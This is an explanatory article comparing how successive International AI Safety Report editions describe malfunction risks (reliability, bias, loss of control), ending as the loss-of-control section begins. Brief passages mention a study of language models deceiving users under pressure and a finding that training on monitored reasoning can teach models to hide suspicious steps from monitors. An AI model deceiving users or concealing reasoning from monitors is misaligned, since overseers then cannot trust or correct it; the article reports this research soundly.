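# How the International AI Safety Report changed its account of malfunction risks after May 2024

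## The two reports and how to compare them

The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications in which independent experts summarise the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause, and which technical methods reduce that harm. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, is AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The series does not assess "narrow" AI, which does one job or a few similar ones, although the writers sometimes use evidence about it. Governments started the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in the United Kingdom, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the beginning.

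The first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2024), is usually known as the Interim Report. It came out on 17 May 2024, just before the AI Seoul Summit. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2025), or the 2025 Report, followed on 29 January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Both editions cover risks from malfunctions, their category for harm that AI systems cause when users don't intend any. Examples include a chatbot inventing a legal citation and a recruitment tool marking down older applicants.

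The two accounts of malfunctions differ a good deal, partly because of research from the months between the editions and partly because the text was rearranged and rewritten. A reader comparing the two texts cannot always tell which of these caused a particular difference.

### Who wrote them

The nations present at Bletchley, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The UK government provided a secretariat through its AI Safety Institute and agreed that the scientists would be completely independent. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated members to an Expert Advisory Panel, which helped set the scope of the Interim Report and later commented on a full draft. A separate group wrote the text, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center as lead writer and Sören Mindermann of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, as scientific lead. In total,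 75 experts contributed, including the panel and the senior advisers.

The number rose to 96 for the 2025 Report, and the OECD gained a seat on the panel. All sixteen members of the first writing group stayed on and thirteen new writers joined them, so a change of vocabulary between the editions may only reflect the new writers. Bengio is ultimately responsible for both texts. Neither recommends policies or represents the views of the governments that backed it.

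The experts produced the Interim Report in six months, and in a closing note Bengio conceded that the short time had left "many important issues unaddressed or only covered briefly". He expected the next edition to draw on more research and, in some cases, to be more explicit about how compelling a study is, given its methods. He had also kept companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, and now invited them and civil society groups to submit evidence. The reviewers of the 2025 Report accordingly include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Zhipu, as well as bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND. Much of what the 2025 Report adds may therefore have been known when the Interim Report was written, so an addition is not necessarily a new discovery.

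Writing of the 2025 Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio described them in a separate note at the front of the report. He asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished their risk assessments. The risk chapter stops at 5 December, so new research had a little over six months to appear.

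### Three categories, three headings

Both editions sort risks into the same three categories. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI, for instance through scams, cyber attacks or biological weapons. Malfunctions come second. Systemic risks arise from the wide development and adoption of the technology, and range from job losses to privacy and copyright. Each category even contains the same number of risks in both editions: four, three and six. Within malfunctions, the headings and their approximate length, going by the contents lists, are these:

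| Interim Report, section 4.2 | 2025 Report, section 2.2 |
|---|---|
| Risks from product functionality issues (2 pages) | Reliability issues (4 pages) |
| Risks from bias and underrepresentation (2 pages) | Bias (8 pages) |
| Loss of control (3 pages) | Loss of control (10 pages) |

The headings don't reliably show what changed. The first pair appears to name two different problems, since users can misunderstand a product that works consistently. The later heading in the second pair drops a word, but the section may still cover that topic. The third pair is identical, but the text under that heading more than tripled in length.

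Section length is also a poor guide, because the whole report grew. The text before the reference list takes up about 90 pages in the Interim Report and about 230 in the 2025 Report, roughly two and a half times as many. The section on reliability only doubled in length, so it makes up a smaller share of the 2025 Report.

### The 2025 template

Sections in the Interim Report open with a box of key information and then follow no set order. The risk sections in the 2025 Report are more regular. Each defines its key terms, states what is new since the Interim Report, identifies gaps in the evidence and sets out a challenge for policymakers. Bengio writes in the foreword to the 2025 Report that the experts restructured the text to make it more relevant to policymakers, and he mentions the evidence gaps and policy challenges in particular.

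The statement of what is new is the obvious place to start a comparison. But it is a few lines long and the writers chose what to include, so it cannot replace checking the underlying sources.

The other parts of the template can make old material look new. The Interim Report, for example, had already noted that researchers had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control, and its section on bias ended with a call for more research. When such a doubt reappears as an "evidence gap", the experts have not become less certain. The policy challenges describe difficulties that officials face, and adding them does not mean that the experts have begun to recommend laws.

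### What came after January 2025

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl said they were publishing a first Key Update, a short report on selected developments, because the field was moving too fast for annual reports alone. The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) appeared on 15 October 2025 and covers capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second Key Update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November.

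Neither text goes through the malfunction risks one by one, because the scope of each is limited. Giving bias little space in a text about safeguards, for instance, doesn't show that the experts had changed their minds about bias.

The second full edition, the 2026 Report, came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). It covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) reports over 100 contributors and 29 nominating countries, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. It lists Mindermann and Privitera, who led the work on the two earlier editions, as advisers to the Chair, appointed for the planning phase. This change in roles is a reason to treat differences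 in phrasing between 2025 and 2026 with even more caution than those between 2024 and 2025.

No further Key Update was known by early December 2026. The Australian government's page on the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026, still describes that update as the second of two. This is modest evidence that no third had appeared by June, because officials can revise a page without updating its introduction.

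On 1 July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel is a separate body, and its report is neither a Key Update nor a new edition in the series, though it is easy to mistake for one.

### Sorting the changes

Each change between two editions can go under one of three labels.

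- **New evidence:** the later edition rests a claim on research that appeared after the earlier one. For the 2025 Report that means after May 2024, and for the 2026 Report after 5 December 2024.
- **Reclassification:** the writers have put the same material under another heading, or in another category or chapter.
- **Rewording:** the claim and its support are the same, and only the phrasing differs.

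Some changes earn two labels, as when a familiar finding moves to a new section and picks up a fresh study on arrival.

An older study that the writers first cite in 2025 fits none of the labels neatly. It adds to the report's sources, but researchers already had the finding in May 2024, so it should count as an older study cited late, not as new evidence.

The most common way to get a label wrong is to compare only the sections with matching names. The Interim Report, for example, has about two pages on bias among the malfunctions and another three on fairness in chapter 5, which deals with technical methods. Those three pages cover how developers can correct skewed training data, adjust the training itself or filter a finished model's outputs, and whether complete fairness is possible at all. The contents list of the 2025 Report shows no fairness section in the corresponding chapter, although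 privacy still has one. A reader who compared only those chapters would conclude that the experts had dropped the subject, while one who compared only the bias sections would find that the coverage had quadrupled.

The missing material may have moved to the longer bias section. If it did, the fair comparison is between five pages and eight, an increase of 60 per cent, which is well below the growth of the report as a whole.

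AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight, need the same care. The Interim Report introduces them in its pages on loss of control, but much of its discussion of them is in section 4.4, on "cross-cutting risk factors", which are conditions that make several risks more likely or more severe. The passage on agents also contains two cross-references that are evidently swapped, sending readers to the malicious-use section for accidents and to the product-functionality section for malicious use.

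The 2025 Report has no section of that name, but its third chapter has one on general challenges for risk management and policymaking, split into technical and societal challenges as the risk factors had been. Any passage on agents that looks new or missing needs checking against both that section and the one on loss of control. If the passage appears in the section on general challenges, the experts have reclassified its subject from a factor behind the risks to a difficulty in managing them.

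Discussion of hallucination, the generation of false or misleading content such as an invented citation, is similarly scattered. The Interim Report uses the term in its chapters on capabilities and mitigation and in its list of risk factors, but not in its malfunction section, even though that section describes how lawyers suffered for relying on a model's inaccurate citations.

Dates cause a different kind of error. Bengio had promised a wider reading of the literature, so the 2025 reference list was bound to include work from before May 2024. The year printed beside a reference may not show which work that is, because a 2024 paper could date from January or November, and many papers circulate as preprints long before a conference accepts them. For example, the Interim Report lists a study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, on language models that deceive their users under pressure, under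 the date of a 2024 workshop, though the preprint dates from November 2023. It is safer to match references by author and title, and to date each finding from when it first became public.

For example, the 2025 Report's discussion of reliability cites a 2022 study in which programmers using AI wrote less secure code. A reader who first saw the study there could easily mistake it for evidence that emerged after the Interim Report of May 2024.

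The study is well over a year older than the Interim Report, so it is not evidence that emerged between the two editions.

The next step is to look for the claim in the older text. The Interim Report makes a version of it under product functionality. It says that thorough tests of AI-generated code exist, but that experience with real deployments points to critical bugs that people overlook and to confusing or misleading edits. It adds that the effect could be especially large where AI guides programmers or automates part of their work, and it cites references 442 to 444 for the passage. The worry about AI-assisted programming was therefore in print in May 2024. The 2025 example is narrower, since insecure code is only one kind of faulty code, and it is easier to grasp because it concerns what programmers did with the tool.

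The label depends on whether the 2022 study was already among those three citations, and the wording of the passage does not settle this. If it was, the 2025 Report reworded an existing point and put it under a new heading. If it was not, the 2025 Report added an older study to support an existing worry. The entry therefore has to stay open. Either way, the 2025 Report is more specific about insecure code, but the research behind this example had not changed since May 2024.

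## From product functionality to reliability

The Interim Report raises its concern about faulty AI-written code in section 4.2.1, which is mostly about what people believe a product can do. It attributes product functionality issues to "confusion or misinformation" about a system's capabilities. Someone who overestimates a system may rely on it for work it cannot do and be harmed when it fails.

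The report gives three reasons for such misjudgements. Evaluators struggle to design tests that cover everything a general-purpose system might do. Some faults appear only in real use, so even an informative test can miss them. And companies may not tell users enough about a product's limits. The report adds that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk, as in many other markets.

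### The borrowed table

The Interim Report sorted the failures using a table reproduced from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). Deborah Raji also belonged to the writing groups of both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that scholars and policymakers too readily assume that they do. Raji and her three co-authors started with a database of over 800 AI incidents and controversies, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and grouped them by cause.

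| Failure mode | Types | A case from the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Researchers claimed to infer criminality from a person's appearance |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after discarding two thirds of its records as faulty |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness; adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
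| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | A start-up sold "AI" accounting that human accountants mostly did by hand |

A task is conceptually impossible when no plausible link exists between the data and the thing to predict, as with faces and criminality. It is practically impossible when the necessary data don't exist. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in the second group, because nobody has accurate records of when and where all crimes occur. The Interim Report's version of the table mistakenly has "Conceptually Possible" instead of "Conceptually Impossible". The UK government's web edition, updated in October 2025, still contains the error.

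The table fits the section around it rather loosely. Only communication failures are chiefly about what people are told about a product, while engineering and post-deployment failures are mostly faults in the product or its use. The Interim Report connected them by suggesting that many of the other failures might result from people misjudging what a model can do. This emphasis on confusion was largely the Interim Report's own, since Raji and colleagues say only that communication failures often occur alongside other problems.

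The cases also end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and many involve narrow systems. The Interim Report therefore discussed language models in the text around the table. One example was that models lack information about events after their training, a problem developers have since reduced by letting models look things up in databases. Another was that models have trouble with negation, which can lead them to confuse advice for and against a course of action. The 2022 paper already included a case of this, in which a language model in Google's search engine was asked what to do during a seizure and returned a list of what not to do.

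### Reliability in the 2025 Report

Section 2.2.1 of the 2025 Report defines reliability as an AI system's "ability to consistently perform its intended function". This makes the system's performance the main subject. A new table replaces the borrowed one:

| Type of reliability issue | Examples in the 2025 Report |
|---|---|
| Confabulations or hallucinations | Citing legal precedents or reduced-fare policies that do not exist |
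| Common-sense reasoning failures | Getting basic calculations or simple causal relationships wrong |
| Contextual knowledge failures | Giving inaccurate medical information or outdated news |

The 2022 table sorts failures by how they arise and the 2025 table by what the user sees, so their categories don't correspond one to one. An invented legal precedent is a hallucination in the 2025 table, but in the 2022 table it could be a robustness issue, or a communication failure if the seller had promised accurate legal research.

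The 2025 Report names two key causes, first technological limitations and then misconceptions about models. The Interim Report had treated misconceptions as the problem itself and the technical difficulty of testing as one of their causes. The 2025 Report also attributes the problem partly to the incentive to release products before evaluating them properly.

### The bar exam under both frames

The International AI Safety Report kept one long example almost unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers. OpenAI placed this score in the top 10 per cent of test takers. The older GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

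In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) argued that OpenAI's estimate of GPT-4's percentile was too high. GPT-4's score is close to the 90th percentile in data from February sittings in Illinois, but those sittings include many people who failed in July and who score well below test takers in general. Using a July sitting instead, Martínez put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on essays. The estimates were about the 62nd and 42nd against first-time test takers, and about the 48th and 15th against people who passed.

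The researchers who made the original calculation rejected the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. For a law firm, though, the most useful comparison is with people who passed, because only they can practise.

Both editions of the safety report say that confidence in the high score led some lawyers to use GPT-4 at work, and that they faced professional consequences for its errors, such as inaccurate citations. The Interim Report uses this to illustrate how misjudging a model leads to a bad deployment, while the 2025 Report lists it alongside faulty computer code as an example of unreliable output. The 2025 Report reclassified the example and changed some of the wording, but the re-evaluation predates both editions, since Martínez's paper was ready for publication in January 2024.

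The rewording does change the tone. The 2025 text no longer calls the consequences for the lawyers "severe", and it specifies that they had used the model "without adequate oversight", which puts more of the blame on them. It also states that similar misapprehensions "apply" in medicine, where the Interim Report had said they "are thought to apply".

Neither frame fully explains the case. An inflated percentile helps explain why lawyers trusted the model too much, but not why it got citations wrong, since a model could outscore nine in ten candidates and still invent a precedent. The 2025 frame better explains the wrong citations.

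### What the 2025 Report added

The reduced-fare example comes from a dispute in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada offered bereavement fares but did not allow retroactive applications. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

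The tribunal ruled on 14 February 2024, three months before the Interim Report came out, so the case was not new when it was cited later. It also may not involve general-purpose AI. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the airline may well have been using something simpler.

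Still, the case shows why a section on reliability is useful. Moffatt used an airline's chatbot for an ordinary purpose, asking about the airline's fares. A definition based on failure to perform the intended function plainly covers this, while one based on confusion about a system's capabilities hardly does.

The other additions are mostly tools for finding and measuring failures:

- The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor records incidents after products are released, so that developers can avoid repeating them.
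- The AI Safety Benchmark, from a consortium of industry and academic researchers, tests language-model systems for hazards in particular uses.
- COMPL-AI is an open-source framework that checks models against requirements of the EU AI Act, including robustness, privacy and copyright.

The 2025 Report's section on reliability gives no scores from these tools, and it found no robust evidence that methods for reducing hallucinations work. The executive summary claims new insights since the Interim Report about bias and loss of control, but not about reliability. It mentions known cases of harm and says that evidence on how widespread the failures are remains limited. In 2025 the experts had more ways to measure reliability, but little new evidence that it had improved or worsened.

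### What the change of frame costs

The 2025 Report gives misleading advertising much less space than the Interim Report, which discusses it in both its key points and the body of section 4.2.1. The 2025 Report's executive summary names it as one reason why users may not know a product's limits. The reliability section doesn't name it, but does mention "unsubstantiated claims" and the difficulty of verifying what developers say about their products.

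The two frames suggest different remedies. Researchers need better models and tests to address hallucinations, but a regulator may be able to act against companies' exaggerated claims without waiting for either. Raji and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

The new definition also has a gap that the 2022 paper had identified. Raji and colleagues considered defining functionality as fitness for a product's intended use, but called this incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. A system that is supposed to identify criminals by their faces could give the same answer every time, as its designers intended, and still be worthless. The 2025 Report mentions users who attempt impossible tasks, but it has no separate category for products marketed as able to perform them.

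### Reliability in the Key Updates

The first Key Update has no section on reliability, but in its chapter on capabilities it contrasts high benchmark scores with poor results on realistic work. The best AI agents completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks in customer service simulations and 30 per cent of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. On open-ended web tasks such as planning trips, the best model succeeded 12 per cent of the time.

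The same chapter reports that leading systems could complete software tasks that take a human over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. Although this is a large gain in capability, the measure requires success only half the time, and a tool that fails that often would still be unreliable for most purposes.

The Second Key Update covers methods for making models more reliable, though it often discusses them together with protection against misuse. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn better ratings. If the raters miss an error, the model can learn to repeat it. In 2025, researchers developed ways to correct misleading patterns in the ratings and gave raters tools for spotting mistakes.

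Developers can also monitor a system's inputs, internal computations and outputs, or the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering. Training a model on what monitors find in that reasoning may teach it to leave out the suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted output. Since every method has weaknesses, developers combine several so that one may catch what another misses. The International AI Safety Report found important gaps in the evidence on how well these methods work in practice.

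### Agents and the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the section "Reliability challenges" and defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Its table lists five types of failure. Hallucination and basic reasoning failures remain, but contextual knowledge failures are no longer listed, and the examples of inaccurate medical information and outdated news are now classed as hallucinations. The bereavement fare example also remains.

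The three additions are failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools, and failures among several agents working together. The example of the first is a system that misclassifies images when the lighting or context changes, and Raji and colleagues had already described much the same problem under robustness in 2022. Deliberate attacks, which the borrowed table had listed among post-deployment failures, now have a separate box because the section is about unintended failures.

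The discussion of agents adds much new material. A chatbot's mistake usually has an effect only if a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake. (The reports cover loss of control over such systems separately.) The 2026 Report cites an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. It also finds that failure rates rise with the length of a task. When one agent divides a job among others, an error can spread from agent to agent, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. Evidence of these group failures in deployed systems was still limited, so the case for this risk relies more on reasoning than on recorded harm.

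Bengio and colleagues judge that AI systems have generally become more reliable and less likely to hallucinate since January 2025, though mistakes remain common on complex tasks. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions, even though leading models can pass medical exams.

Developers can reduce hallucinations by having a model retrieve information from a database before it answers, or by training it specifically to be factual. They can also test a system in a restricted environment before releasing it widely. According to the 2026 Report, no combination of methods yet provides the reliability that critical fields need. Developers often cannot predict a particular failure or show that it will not happen.

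The 2026 Report measures hallucinations using November 2025 scores on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short questions that tests how reliably a model recalls facts. Models have improved at this, but the Report finds that even leading ones still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. These errors matter because users tend to trust confident-sounding answers without checking them.

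## From bias and underrepresentation to bias

A system can be accurate on average and still treat some groups worse than others. The Interim Report covers this problem under "bias and underrepresentation", and the 2025 Report covers it under "Bias".

Much of the content is the same in both editions. Both describe bias by race, gender, age and disability, and both attribute much of it to training data that are mostly in English and mostly reflect Western cultures. They also share examples from narrow AI, such as racial bias in facial recognition and gender-neutral internet searches that return mostly men.

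The 2025 Report rewords the heading to drop "underrepresentation" but still covers the topic. Both editions describe underrepresentation as a cause of bias, because a model learns less about people who seldom appear in its data. The 2025 Report adds the example of a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi, which will not work as expected if its data come from mothers in urban Canada. The cross-reference at the end of the 2025 section still uses the old name, pointing to risk management practices for "bias and underrepresentation".

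The definition changed more. The Interim Report calls a decision biased if protected characteristics such as gender or race skew it. The 2025 Report defines bias as systematic errors that favour "certain groups or worldviews", so the term can also cover political bias.

### What the 2025 Report added

The Interim Report has one sentence on political bias, which says that training on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, had made models more politically biased. The 2025 Report has a full paragraph. It says that some systems lean progressive and others centrist or conservative, and that the same system can lean differently depending on the language of the question. In one study, a system gave more conservative answers in languages associated with more conservative societies. The 2025 Report also cites initial evidence that biased systems can influence users'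 political opinions. This evidence comes from an October 2024 study, published after the Interim Report, but the finding that models have political leanings is older.

The experts also added a table of the points at which bias can enter a system. These are some of its examples:

| Stage | How bias can enter |
|---|---|
| Data collection | A news dataset relies mainly on sources with one ideology |
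| Annotation | Annotators label the speech of poorer people as unprofessional |
| Curation | Hiring data preserve an employer's past preferences |
| Pre-processing | Developers leave age or gender out of a healthcare model |
| Training | 80 per cent of the labelled images show men |
| Deployment | An English-only model serves people who speak other languages |
| Evaluation | Developers test the model mostly on American material |
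| Feedback | A recommendation system learns from users' biased choices |

A medical prediction can depend on age and gender, so a model that ignores them, as in the pre-processing example, may do worse for some patients, even though leaving them out sounds fair. The Interim Report had already listed skewed data, choices during development and premature deployment as causes of bias, so the table mostly adds detail to known causes.

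Among new developments since May 2024, the 2025 Report lists bias against dialects, gender bias in Hindi models and "homogeneity bias", in which a model portrays some social groups as more alike than others. The date of the main dialect study is clear, but the papers on Hindi and homogeneity, both from the same 2024 conference, may have been public before the Interim Report, so it is uncertain whether they count as new.

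### The dialect study

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by how they write. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One version might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they asked 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to complete a sentence about the kind of person who would say this, and compared the probabilities of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" for each version. A second test used unpaired tweets in the two dialects, which is more realistic but lets differences in topic affect the result. The two tests gave broadly consistent results, and the figures below combine them.

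The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they chose to convict in 68.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 62.1 per cent for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases respectively. These rates show that dialect can shift a model's decision, but they don't predict real verdicts, because courts don't decide cases on a tweet alone.

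Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They scored the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans, from -2 for very negative to 2 for very positive. After training with human feedback, the average rose from -0.2 to 1.0 when they asked about African Americans openly, but only from -1.1 to -1.0 when they asked the models to judge speakers whose race was revealed only through dialect.

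The preprint reporting the main experiment appeared in March 2024, two months before the Interim Report, but only the 2025 Report cites it. The 2025 Report uses dialect as its example of the subtle biases that research "has uncovered" since the Interim Report, and lists the preprint first among its new citations. Another paper in the same group of citations, on American values in GPT-3, dates from 2022.

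The problem persists in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 of them, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about 15 pairs of short self-introductions that differed only in dialect. On average, the models judged the writer hireable 31 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. The gap ran in this direction for all 19 models and was statistically significant for 14. The gap for "professional tone" was larger, at 77 points, but it is harder to interpret because a model might be describing how employers react to a dialect. The sample of 15 pairs is also small.

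Törnberg got the opposite result with names. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White names in otherwise identical texts. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the form of bias that is easiest to check.

### The CV-screening study

The other main addition concerned names. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Screening software can use these numbers to rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. Wilson and Caliskan simulated this kind of selection to test whether names associated with a race and gender affected which CVs were selected.

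According to the 2025 Report, which cites this study, models often favoured White women's names over Black women's names, and in some cases Black men fared worst. A later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), also reports significant discrimination by some systems, especially against Black men. The study's preprint came out in July 2024, after the Interim Report, so this is new evidence.

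The experts nevertheless became more cautious about the general claim it supports. The Interim Report stated that AI systems "exhibit a tendency" towards intersectional bias, which affects people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. The 2025 Report states that systems "may exhibit" such bias and describes the evidence as "nascent and inconclusive". The added studies give some reason for this caution because their results differ on who fares worst, with one finding the worst outcomes for Hispanic men.

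Later audits have produced even less uniform results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 chat models to act as hiring managers and decide whether to invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women.

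Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias has reversed, and add that favouring either group is unfair. Their audit covers one model, which is weak evidence for a claim about the whole 2023 generation. The audit doesn't overturn the CV-screening study either, because a chat model that answers yes or no works differently from an embedding model that ranks documents. The direction of bias also depends on the model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names against the same CVs without names, and found that some models rated the named versions lower and others rated them higher.

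On intersectional bias, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models played job-seekers and rated their interest in job advertisements. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, simulated Black women gave an average score of 6.80 out of 10 and simulated Black men 6.78, the lowest of any racial group. Scores differed by race but hardly by gender, so there was no sign of a compounded effect of the two. However, a model's guess at an applicant's interest is only indirect evidence about hiring.

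### Two verdicts on mitigation

The Interim Report calls bias "an unsolved problem" and says that reliable methods to fully remove discrimination "remain elusive". The key information in the 2025 Report is more optimistic, stating that technical methods "have led to substantial improvements, but do not always work". A policymaker who read only these summaries would conclude that the field had advanced a good deal in eight months.

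The body of the 2025 Report doesn't support that conclusion. It says that methods for reducing bias "are not reliable" and can create new biases, and that robust efforts are still at an early stage. It notes that research on mitigation has increased, but says much more progress is needed to know how well the methods will work in real systems. It also says it remains unclear how to measure bias in general, and so how to tell when developers have reduced it enough.

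The change of verdict is mainly a rewording. The two statements are compatible, since a method can reduce bias considerably in many cases and still fail unpredictably in others, and the section gives no before-and-after figures for the improvements.

A well-known failure of Google's image generator Gemini shows why bias is difficult to correct. Gemini depicted women of colour as American senators of the 1800s and German soldiers of the Second World War as ethnically diverse. The 2025 Report suggests that developers may have tried to ensure racial diversity without foreseeing requests for historical scenes. The images date from February 2024, so this case was not new evidence either.

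### Why fairness criteria conflict

The 2025 Report also cites an "impossibility theorem", according to which a system may be unable to meet every criterion of fairness at once. One of the report's sources for this is Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 paper on tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

Suppose that such a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 50 per cent will reoffend, and in group B, 20 per cent. The tool has the same recall in both groups: it flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend. It also has the same precision: 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. This seems fair, but the numbers work out as follows:

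| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% recall) | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged (80% precision) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a false flag as the same kind of person in group B. The general formula is:

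false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If precision and recall are equal across the groups, only the first term can differ, and it depends entirely on the base rate. The conflict therefore disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

Developers could lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent, but at 80 per cent precision the tool could then flag only 125 people in the group, 100 of them correctly, and its recall would fall to 20 per cent. Better engineering cannot settle which error matters more, because that is a moral question.

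The 2025 Report also notes that some researchers argue a system can meet several fairness criteria at once "to a significant extent". The theorem rules out meeting them all exactly, but a system can come close when base rates are similar. With base rates of 30 and 25 per cent, for example, the same precision and recall give false positive rates of about 8.6 and 6.7 per cent, a gap that many people might accept. The Report also cites empirical studies in which reducing bias reduced accuracy only slightly. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to give up on fairness, but someone has to choose which criteria come first when base rates differ widely.

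The result applies most directly to systems that sort people into two groups, such as applicants to interview or reject. A chatbot that writes stories about lazy or clever characters has no false positive rate, though its stories may still be biased. The change is a reclassification, since the cited papers on both sides are from before 2024 and the Interim Report had already discussed the limits of fairness in its chapter on technical methods.

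### Bias after January 2025

The two Key Updates and the 2026 Report have no section on bias. The 2026 Report's part on malfunctions covers only reliability and loss of control.

The 2026 Report deliberately omits bias because it focuses on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, this makes its scope narrower than that of the 2025 Report, which also covered "bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The experts narrowed the scope of the series without reassessing bias or moving it elsewhere, so none of the three labels fits this change.

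Bengio defends the decision in the foreword, writing that it followed extensive consultation, that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN's scientific panel on AI. The 2026 Report also cites in support the Bletchley Declaration, issued after the 2023 summit, which singled out safety risks at the frontier, such as misuse and loss of control, and separately recognised broader concerns such as fairness and privacy.

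This division of labour is reasonable, but the boundary is debatable. Hallucination is not a new problem either, and it stayed in the Report. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger dialect prejudice in larger models than in smaller ones, which suggests that some biases can grow with capabilities. Bias is also not limited to older systems. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, an American federal judge ruled that Workday must face claims that its AI screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. In another foreword to the 2026 Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South, but he does not object to the narrower scope.

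In the International AI Safety Report series itself, the most recent full assessment of bias is still the one from January 2025.

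## How the account of loss of control changed

Loss of control is the only malfunction risk that has kept the same heading in all three full editions. The definition has changed each time:

| Edition | What loss of control means |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Society cannot meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm |
| January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it |
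| February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible |

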